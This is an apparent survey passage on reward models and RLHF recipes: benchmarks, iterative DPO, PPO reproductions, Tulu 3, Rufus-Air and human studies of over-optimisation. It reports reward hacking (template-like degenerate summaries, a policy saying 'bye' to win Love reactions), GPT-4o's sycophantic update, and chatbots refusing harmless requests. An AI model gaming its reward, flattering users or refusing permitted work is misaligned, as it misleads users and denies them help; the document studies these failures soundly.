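The scores below come from Liu and colleagues, who ran older and newer models on the same benchmarks. RewardBench 2 replaces the original with harder, newly written prompts. RM-Bench uses pairs of answers that differ in small but important details, and some pairs are harder because the wrong answer has a more attractive style. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. The average also includes three other tests of human preference and correctness.

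| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (2024) | 8B | 84.7 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (2024) | 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM (2024) | 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
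| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

FsfairX was trained on Preference 700K, so it is the closest match here to the reward model in RLHF Workflow. A reward model less than a tenth of its size now has a higher average score. The best model in the table leads FsfairX by 12 points on RewardBench but by more than 20 on each of the other three benchmarks shown. RewardBench has also become a poor way to choose between good reward models, because Skywork-Reward v0.2 scores 8 points higher than FsfairX on it but 6 points lower on RM-Bench. Even the newer benchmarks only partly predict how well a policy trained with a given reward model will perform.

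The choice of base model still matters. The two largest Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table have the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the one built on Llama 3.1 scores 6.5 points higher on average.

These models also have faults that a single accuracy figure does not show. Fein and colleagues tested three of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models and two others. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer order by removing one direction from the reward model's hidden states. For length, for example, the method subtracts the average hidden state of concise answers from that of long ones, then removes the component along that difference. The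 biases involving flattery and particular models' styles were too complex for this correction.

Teams now often download a reward model instead of training one. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model. The recipe uses the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and no new human labels. The team first checked the reward model on three public datasets. The gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers was widest on HelpSteer3, averaging 6.7 points, against 4.2 on HH-RLHF. During training, however, it scored new answers to HelpSteer3's more complex prompts inconsistently. Memorisation may explain some of the wide gap, since Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on public preference data that could have included those pairs. The reward model was also unreliable on instructions with many constraints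 and on tool-use tasks, so a recipe needs other kinds of reward there.

Researchers still train new judges on older datasets. *RRC* used HelpSteer3, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 samples, most of them from Skywork-Preference and UltraFeedback.

### What others need to reproduce a judge

Anyone with a reward model's weights can use it as a judge, but finding out why it makes a particular mistake, or correcting the data and retraining it, also requires the training data. InternLM2-Reward, for example, has public weights, but its 2.4 million training pairs are private. Liu and colleagues announce the release of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. They describe SynPref-40M as a collection whose sources permit redistribution, but that doesn't mean they have released the 26 million curated pairs.

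To retrain a judge, another team needs:

- the exact pairs that remained after cleaning, with their sources and licences
- the starting checkpoint, the loss and the text format used for prompts and answers
- the batch size, learning-rate schedule, number of epochs and maximum length
- the rule for choosing the final checkpoint, and the method for removing benchmark questions from the training data.

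For reproducing the training set, the data files matter more than the paper's description. Dong and colleagues list ten datasets with 849,000 pairs in their paper, while Liu and colleagues describe Preference 700K as a combination of eight sources. Someone who rebuilt the data from the paper could easily end up with a different training set. Dong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by publishing their processed datasets and filtering script.

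Repeating the labelling as well requires the annotators' instructions, their individual verdicts and the rule for combining them. If language models supplied labels, it also requires the prompts and exact model versions. Proprietary models make the labelling harder to repeat because a provider can change or withdraw a version at any time. SynPref-40M was labelled using many proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, later, versions of Gemini and Grok with web search. Search results change from day to day, so even the original team could not repeat the search-based labelling exactly. If the existing labels were public, they would still be enough to retrain the judge.

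Labels from a proprietary model also pass on its errors. GPT-4 agreed with only 86.0% of RewardBench's labels, and it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Better labellers reduce the problem, but the reward model still depends on them. On the seven benchmarks, a combined vote of the language models that helped to label SynPref-40M averages 86.0, and the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8. An experimental version that also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed averages 88.6, so a reward model can score higher than the models that helped to label its data.

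Teams working separately on reward models can inherit the same errors without realising it. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. An ensemble of these models would therefore give little protection against over-optimisation.

OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of datasets with GPT-4 labels, even when the datasets are free to download. The terms can also cover the answers that annotators compare. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations with text from other models, and made an agreement with Mistral to release answers from two of its models.

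## Open recipes: the training loop and its results

Dong and colleagues used their reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model in three rounds. In each round, the current policy answers new prompts, the reward model picks the best and worst answer to each, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The final model beat Meta's chat version of the same base model on three chat benchmarks. Other open recipes use reinforcement learning to maximise a reward model's score, which has worked well on some tasks but brought no gain on others.

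### The loop step by step

The recipe starts from Llama-3-8B, Meta's pretrained model without any chat training. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned it themselves on public instruction data for one epoch, so that outsiders could repeat every step. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is the reference policy throughout.

They then took 60,000 prompts from six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, and used 20,000 in each round. A round has four steps:

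1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. (A lower temperature makes the policy pick likely tokens more often.)
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair, and drops the pair if the two are identical.
4. DPO trains the policy for two epochs.

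Dong and colleagues set the DPO coefficient (β earlier, η in their paper) to 0.1. The learning rate peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and each update uses 128 pairs. Answers can be up to 2,048 tokens long.

The reward model stays fixed in all three rounds, so each round adds new answers but no new human judgement. The model card for Salesforce's *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R*, the released version of the policy, confirms that training used no additional labels from people or GPT-4. In this respect, the loop is like PPO with a fixed reward model, except that it generates new answers every 20,000 prompts instead of at every step.

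Dong and colleagues do not make clear how many answers they generated per prompt. They give the number as n = 8, but also describe generating 20,000 × 16 answers per round. Eight answers at each of two temperatures would explain both figures, but their algorithm divides n between the temperatures. A team repeating the work would therefore have to generate either 160,000 or 320,000 answers per round. The instructions for the released code do not resolve the discrepancy. Both an early version, *online rlhf*, and a later one, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024), use four answers per prompt in their examples, all at a temperature of 1.0. The early version's example also uses a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the paper's.

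Each round continues from the previous round's checkpoint. Dong and colleagues report that this halved the training time with no loss of performance. Their written algorithm trains on all earlier pairs in every round, but the halved time suggests that each round trains only on its own pairs. Three rounds on new pairs alone would use 60,000 pairs, while restarting each round from the SFT model on all the data so far would use 120,000 (20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000). Which pairs each round uses is therefore another setting to check in the code.

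Continuing worked worst in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where policies often trained far past their peak in each round. The rounds here are much gentler, with two epochs over 20,000 pairs taking about 310 updates, so the policy may never have degraded enough for continuing to hurt.

### Why the best and worst answers

The idea behind these pairs comes from theory on exploration. Comparing two answers reveals little about what people want if the answers are similar, or if earlier comparisons have already settled the point on which they differ. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the theoretical work behind the recipe, analyses how a learner can choose more useful comparisons.

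Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with unknown weights. A comparison gives information about the weights only through the difference δ between the two answers' features. In simplified form, the remaining uncertainty about a comparison is proportional to

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ), where Σ = λI + the sum of δδᵀ over earlier comparisons.

Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and λ = 1. If 99 earlier pairs each differed by one unit only in length, Σ has the values 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair that differs by one unit only in length then has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit only in accuracy has an uncertainty of 1, so the second comparison is far more useful.

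The theoretical algorithm uses two policies to generate each pair of answers. The first is the best policy according to the data so far. The second is chosen to produce answers whose value relative to the first policy's answers is most uncertain, while staying fairly close to the first policy in KL divergence. If the reward depends on d features, the algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best in at most about d rounds, using about d/ε² comparisons per round, ignoring logarithmic factors.

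Nobody can compute this uncertainty exactly for a large neural network. Dong and colleagues therefore replaced the two policies with the best-of-8 and worst-of-8 versions of the current policy. These differ greatly in reward, but each has a KL divergence of at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, from the policy that generated the answers.

For normally distributed scores, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The average gap between the best and worst answers is 2.1 for four answers, 2.8 for eight and 3.5 for 16. Wider gaps make the labels more reliable. If the reward model's errors are independent, normal and as variable as the true reward, it ranks a random pair correctly 75% of the time and the best and worst of eight correctly about 96% of the time.

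Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers does not protect against systematic errors, however. If the relationship between reward and length is linear, the reward model's correlation of 0.06 with length makes the best of eight answers about 0.17 standard deviations longer than the worst. For UltraRM-13B, the difference is 0.54 standard deviations. A gap of 0.17 is hard to notice in any one pair, but together 20,000 pairs push the policy towards longer answers.

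The heuristic also departs from the theory in a more basic way. The theory calls for comparisons with uncertain outcomes and assumes that a judge with the true preferences will decide them, whereas the loop selects the pairs on which the reward model is most certain and uses the same model to decide them. Its exploration helps the policy find answers that the reward model scores highly, but cannot reveal where the reward model is wrong. Asghari and colleagues instead sent the pairs that their reward model was least certain about to a separate judge.

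### Results of three rounds

Dong and colleagues used three chat benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a GPT-4 version's answers, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from real users and has no length correction. The table also shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a programming test.

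| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 | 79.6 | 61.6 |

Iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO is much larger than the sampling error of roughly two points in the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates. But fresh answers may not explain the whole lead. The offline model trained for one epoch on Nectar, an existing preference dataset, so its prompts, labels and amount of training also differed. A cleaner test would be to generate answers to all 60,000 prompts with the SFT model, label the answers with the same reward model and train once on the result.

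The choice of judge also matters, because OpenAI's models labelled most of the reward model's training data and the policy may have learned to write answers that GPT-4 in particular rates highly. In the examples Dong and colleagues print, online training made the answers more detailed and added numbered lists, bullet points and bold text. They consider this clearer structure a key reason for the higher win rate. The final model scored slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval (31.3 against 30.2) but lower on Arena-Hard (29.1 against 37.9).

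The chat gains came with only small losses on other benchmarks. Compared with the SFT model, iterative DPO lost 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, both programming tests, and gained on four other academic benchmarks. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The SFT model scored 53.4, and the final model scored 60.4 according to one table and 62.2 according to another. The team also reports 62.2 under the name RLHFlow, which it uses to publish its code. Offline DPO achieved most of these academic gains without repeated rounds.

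The team later ran three rounds from a better SFT model and published the academic scores after each one:

| Benchmark | New SFT model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 41.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | 83.4 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| MMLU | 64.8 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.9 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 64.7 |

More than half of the improvement on MATH and TruthfulQA came in the first round, and there was no general decline by the third. The length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7 to 31.3, while the average answer grew from 1,175 to 2,157 tokens. The new SFT model had scored 11 points higher on MATH than the original, but the final win rate was almost the same as the 30.9 that RLHFlow lists for the first model. The chat score may therefore depend more on the reward model and the loop than on the starting model's capability.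 This second run is evidence that the recipe works more than once, though it comes from the same group.

### Changing the reward

Dong and colleagues repeated the loop with their own reward model and a penalty of 0.001 points per character, and again with UltraRM-13B as the reward. Lengths in the table are averages over answers to Arena-Hard prompts.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Length | GSM8K | HumanEval |
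|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Own, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 | 63.7 |

The length penalty changes only which answers are labelled preferred and rejected, not the DPO loss. An answer with 1,000 extra characters needs one extra point of reward to keep its rank. A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73%, so the penalty is substantial for long answers.

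The length penalty shortened answers by 42%. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by almost seven points, but the Arena-Hard score fell by seven and ended slightly below offline DPO. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards long answers. The UltraRM policy fits this explanation, since it wrote the longest answers and beat the concise policy on Arena-Hard despite doing far worse on AlpacaEval. But the shorter answers may also have left out useful material, especially on difficult prompts. Results on the academic benchmarks were mixed, with small gains on some and small losses on others.

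The UltraRM result shows how much the training loop depends on its reward model. After three rounds of fresh answers, the policy trained with UltraRM scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval, below offline DPO's 22.5, although it was about two points ahead on Arena-Hard. Dong and colleagues attribute its weaker academic scores partly to UltraRM's poor judgement of reasoning. For example, UltraRM may favour code with many comments that look helpful but that people find useless. Although DPO's training loss was lower with UltraRM's labels, probably because its preferences were simpler and easier to learn, the lower loss did not indicate a better policy here.

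Dong and colleagues also describe a higher-scoring result that they didn't present as their main one. With different starting checkpoints and more epochs, they could reach 35.7 on Arena-Hard and 44.8 on AlpacaEval, above the 40.5 AlpacaEval score of Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest proprietary models. But performance on academic benchmarks dropped significantly, and the team chose the published model after people had evaluated answers to randomly selected prompts.

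This looks like over-optimisation, since scores from a GPT-4 judge rose while independent measures of ability fell. The evidence is not conclusive, because longer training on a narrow set of prompts can also make a model forget skills, even with a perfect reward. The team gives no academic scores for the run, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. They warn that small models can overfit chat benchmarks and that results depend on the judge's configuration. Their published model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3 to 37.2 when they used a different GPT-4 configuration.

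### Open reproductions of PPO

PPO is harder to reproduce than DPO because small programming choices can decide whether training works. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) recreated the work of OpenAI's Stiennon and colleagues on summarising Reddit posts. They chose summarisation because summaries are short, quick to generate and easier to judge than answers to general instructions.

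"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" describes training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds. SFT used 116,722 human-written summaries, and reward-model training used 92,858 human comparisons. During PPO, the models generated a million summaries with a KL coefficient of 0.05. All three stages used the same learning rate, so other teams would not need a compute-heavy search for settings.

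The reproduction succeeded for the larger models. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Both larger models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Reward-model accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose with model size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%.

Two of the smallest policies over-optimised badly. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The summaries ran words together without spaces and ended with a request for advice. At 85 nats, the KL penalty subtracts about 4.3 points, yet these policies received a higher reward after the penalty than the other runs. The optimiser had maximised the reward as intended, and the fault lay in the 1-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on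 only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. There were four seeds per size, and these failures also show that a single successful run can be misleading.

Huang and colleagues document more than 20 implementation details, including how to handle the end of a summary. The reward model learns to score a summary at a special end-of-text token, so a summary without that token has no valid score. The program gives such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the 53-token limit. A common mistake is to pad short examples with the end-of-text token. Training then ignores that token, and the model never learns to stop. A developer could easily mistake the resulting long answers for length bias in the reward model.

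They also trained DPO on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes, DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs than the separate reward model. They suggest this is because a reward model can change its score easily through its final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. The accuracy gap is a reason to keep a separate reward model even if DPO later trains the policy.

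Memory is the other obstacle to PPO. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents software that schedules PPO's four models across GPUs more efficiently, including models with more than 70 billion parameters. The software also supports DPO and rejection sampling, so a team can compare methods without changing tools.

### Tülu 3 and the move to checkable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) is an open recipe for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers first compared several training methods on UltraFeedback, starting each from the same early SFT model. The scores are averages over a set of benchmarks. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

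| Method | Settings tried | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model. But the developers tried six settings for it and two for PPO, so the comparison favours DPO. The DPO scores also varied by more than ten points across those settings. With the best-scoring coefficient and learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the score from 57.3 to 53.4. In a later, more detailed comparison of PPO and DPO, the developers trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it.

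Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens before applying the coefficient:

margin = (β/|y⁺|) · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − (β/|y⁻|) · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)].

With β = 5, the multiplier is 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token one. A long answer therefore cannot get a large implicit reward just by adding up small changes over many tokens. Dong and colleagues' penalty changes the labels, while this method keeps them and changes how much the policy learns from them.

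For the main dataset, four models from a varied pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one. The final mixtures contain 271,409 pairs for the smaller model and 334,302 for the larger.

In the data experiments, including answers from the SFT model itself gave better results than using only other models' answers, which supports sampling from the current policy even when training has a single round. More distinct prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. On UltraFeedback, 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000 pairs from the same 64,000 prompts. These results favour using new prompts in each round, as Dong and colleagues did.

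A team without access to GPT-4o would lose little by using an open model to label its data. On a sample of 10,000 prompts, policies trained on labels from Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.2 on average, compared with 57.3 for those trained on GPT-4o's labels. Labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave an average of 56.6.

*Tulu 3* also uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), from the group behind RLHF Workflow, similarly replaced the reward model with rules for checking mathematical answers, but kept iterative DPO, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Rules remove the reward model's biases on such problems, but they cannot grade an open-ended conversation.

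### Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe uses both kinds of reward. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. After SFT, the model goes through six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. Training against a learned reward model comes last. They put it there because the learned reward is the most open to hacking, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. They acknowledge that they have not shown this order to be the best.

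The last stage uses GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2 to train for concise, helpful and harmless answers. Each step samples five answers to each of 768 prompts and makes two updates. The training answers therefore come from a much more recent version of the policy than in iterative DPO, where about 300 updates follow each batch of sampling. GRPO also learns from all five answers rather than only the best and worst.

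Choosing the prompts took several attempts. Training on the full set of HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following. The team then removed examples with missing, empty or degenerate responses, which cut the set from 112,052 to 75,815, even though training used only the prompts. HelpSteer3's more varied prompts were no better, as the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. These failures show that a reward model with high benchmark scores may be safe to optimise on only some kinds of prompt.

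The reward includes a linear length penalty that applies only to over-length answers with positive scores. The cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. For example, the preferred answers in the filtered HH-RLHF data average −4.2. Chang and colleagues do not compare runs with and without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 as the final model. If each iteration used one full batch, the policy had seen about 22,000 prompts and written about 111,000 answers by then, which is less than one full pass through the prompt set. The table shows the results before and after this stage. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers for Arena-Hard v2, IFBench tests instruction-following, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

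| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The stage improved open-ended answers with almost no change in the other skills tested. Creative writing gained most but still scored below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, the official chat model built on the same base. The gains come from one training run and one judge. The team monitored the reward on Arena-Hard v2 prompts during training, so this benchmark was not entirely separate from development. That reward came from the same Skywork model used to train the policy, so over-optimisation could also raise it.

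### Data, hardware and released materials

The recipes' requirements differ widely. The hardware figures for *Tulu 3* cover only DPO, and those for Rufus-Air cover only the stage with a learned reward model.

| Recipe | Policy | Preference data or prompts | Hardware | Published materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 60,000 prompts, labelled by a public reward model | 8 GPUs, implied by the batch settings | Code, prompts, SFT, reward and final models |
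| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | 92,858 human comparisons | Machines with 8 H100s | Code, checkpoints, training records |
| *Tulu 3* | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 271,409 and 334,302 pairs | 80 and 1,216 H100-hours | Code, data, models |
| Chang and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 75,815 prompts, scored by a public reward model | 72 H200s | Settings, data sources, software versions |

For Rufus-Air, the earlier stages used far more compute than the table suggests. SFT alone occupied 512 H200s for about 13 days. A team that only wants to add preference training to an existing chat model can skip those stages, but will probably get different results because it starts from a different model. Chang and colleagues built parts of their training system in-house on top of open-source software.

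Huang and colleagues independently reproduced OpenAI's method and found the same improvement with model size. Outside teams can start iterative DPO from the same SFT model, reward model and prompts as the original. RLHFlow provides a separate set of about 20,000 prompts for each of nine rounds, although the published results cover only three. The released weights also include Salesforce's *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R*, apparently the version with the length penalty, so others can compare the two policies' answers without retraining them.

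## Evidence from human judges and deployed models

In a few studies, people judged policies trained to different degrees. Their ratings rose and then fell with further training, as they did with simulated judges. Developers have also described products that got worse or picked up odd habits because of the rewards used in training.

Over-optimisation may stem from an error in the reward model or in what people reward. One way to tell these apart is to show the trained policy's answers to the people who supplied the labels. If they dislike answers that scored highly, the reward model is wrong. If they like the answers but more careful or better-informed judges do not, the error is in what the raters reward, and a simulated judge cannot reveal it.

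### Summaries optimised to different degrees

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on a language model. They used PPO to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts, with the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model but different KL coefficients. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers' preference fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. The best summaries had a predicted reward about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones, according to OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The reward model had probably been trained on few examples that scored higher, which fits the extremal effect.

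The reward model's training data support this explanation. Only about 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary by a PPO policy. That policy was 1.8 nats from its SFT model, while the over-optimised policy whose summaries the paper prints was about 250 nats away.

Those summaries are barely English. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to try gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In nearly all the printed examples, someone stubbornly does something, often "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" two parts of the writer's life, and the writer begs for help. The policy used this template even where it didn't fit. When a tenant with a broken fridge mentioned several discussions with the landlord, the summary described these as a compromise offer. Stiennon and colleagues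 note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

The rejection of these summaries is clear evidence of reward-model error, because the people who rejected them came from the same group of labellers that had supplied the training data. Their labels also matched the researchers' judgement well. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73%.

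Human judges also confirmed one of Gao and colleagues' findings about optimisers. At the same average reward, labellers rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally, even though PPO had moved further from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues then used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples, to maximise ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and much lower than with the learned reward models. A learned reward model can therefore be optimised further than a simple formula before human preference falls.

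The team later collected about 17,600 more comparisons. Roughly two-thirds included a summary by a PPO policy trained against the flawed reward model, at distances of up to 19 nats. The final policies, trained against the updated reward model, ended at 14 and 18 nats. The published curve is for the earlier reward model, so it does not show how much optimisation the updated one could withstand.

### Why there are so few human studies

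*AlpacaFarm* is the other main study in which human raters evaluated policies at several levels of optimisation. Sixteen crowdworkers supplied the preferences and judged the results. The decline in their approval appeared with PPO and best-of-n, and also with expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers.

Cost helps to explain why such studies are rare. In AlpacaFarm, comparing one policy with a reference model on 805 instructions cost $242. At that price, a curve with ten points would cost $2,420, and running it with five random seeds would cost $12,100. Each win rate would still have a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed. Both studies used small models (1.3 billion parameters for the summary curve and 7 billion for AlpacaFarm). They show that the decline occurs with human judges, but they are a poor guide to where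 the peak would lie in a much larger model.

Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against the first reward model and scored it with the second, so the evaluation drew on human preference data but people did not rate the policy's outputs directly. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

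AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers may also have misjudged quality by favouring longer answers. They preferred the PPO policy to the reference model in 55% of comparisons, against 53% for ChatGPT, although the difference is within sampling error. The paper calls the PPO result surprising and suggests length as the reason. The team had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, while PPO had more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. Because length may have affected the crowdworkers' choices, their approval may not have peaked where quality did.

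### When people reward the wrong thing

OpenAI saw a simpler case in its earlier work on summaries. Labellers wanted to work quickly, and *Fine-tuning GPT-2* describes the rule they could follow: "if the summary copies, then select it." The policy learned to copy, and the labellers thought its summaries were good, though the researchers considered them fairly poor. More labels of the same kind would have taught the reward model to favour copying even more reliably. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers, answering their questions and checking their agreement with the researchers throughout the project.

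Feedback from live users can also change a policy in unwanted ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on answers from Meta's assistant. They then trained policies with three different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to these policies, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

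| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one answer in a thousand receives a Love reaction, so a 28% increase means about 28 more reactions per 100,000 answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

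Love reactions kept rising as their weight increased, so a developer looking only at this measure would have chosen the highest weight. But the policy with that weight began saying goodbye whenever a user's message was unclear. Both trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a love reaction, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. This looks like the causal Goodhart effect, since saying goodbye does not make the conversation pleasant.

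The reward model had seemed reliable before this, because its average score across ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. However, Han and colleagues had not optimised any of those models for Love reactions, so the test could not show what would happen once they did. The evidence of harm is also limited, because the helpfulness scores came from another reward model and not from users.

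### What case reports can establish

A case report can show that a problem occurs in a real product, but not how often. A case becomes public only if someone notices the problem and the developer explains it. Nobody counts the updates that went well, or those that made answers slightly worse without anyone complaining. Product updates also tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a problem.

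People outside the company are in an even weaker position because they see the answers but not the rewards. In 2023, for example, users complained that chatbots refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Many blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert considers this inaccurate because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between caution and helpfulness, and system prompts also played a part. A policy that refuses harmless requests may therefore be following its developer's guidelines.

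### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not meeting OpenAI's expectations. Staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

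The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

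An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the ratings reward scores it two points above. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings reward 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, so training reinforces flattery.

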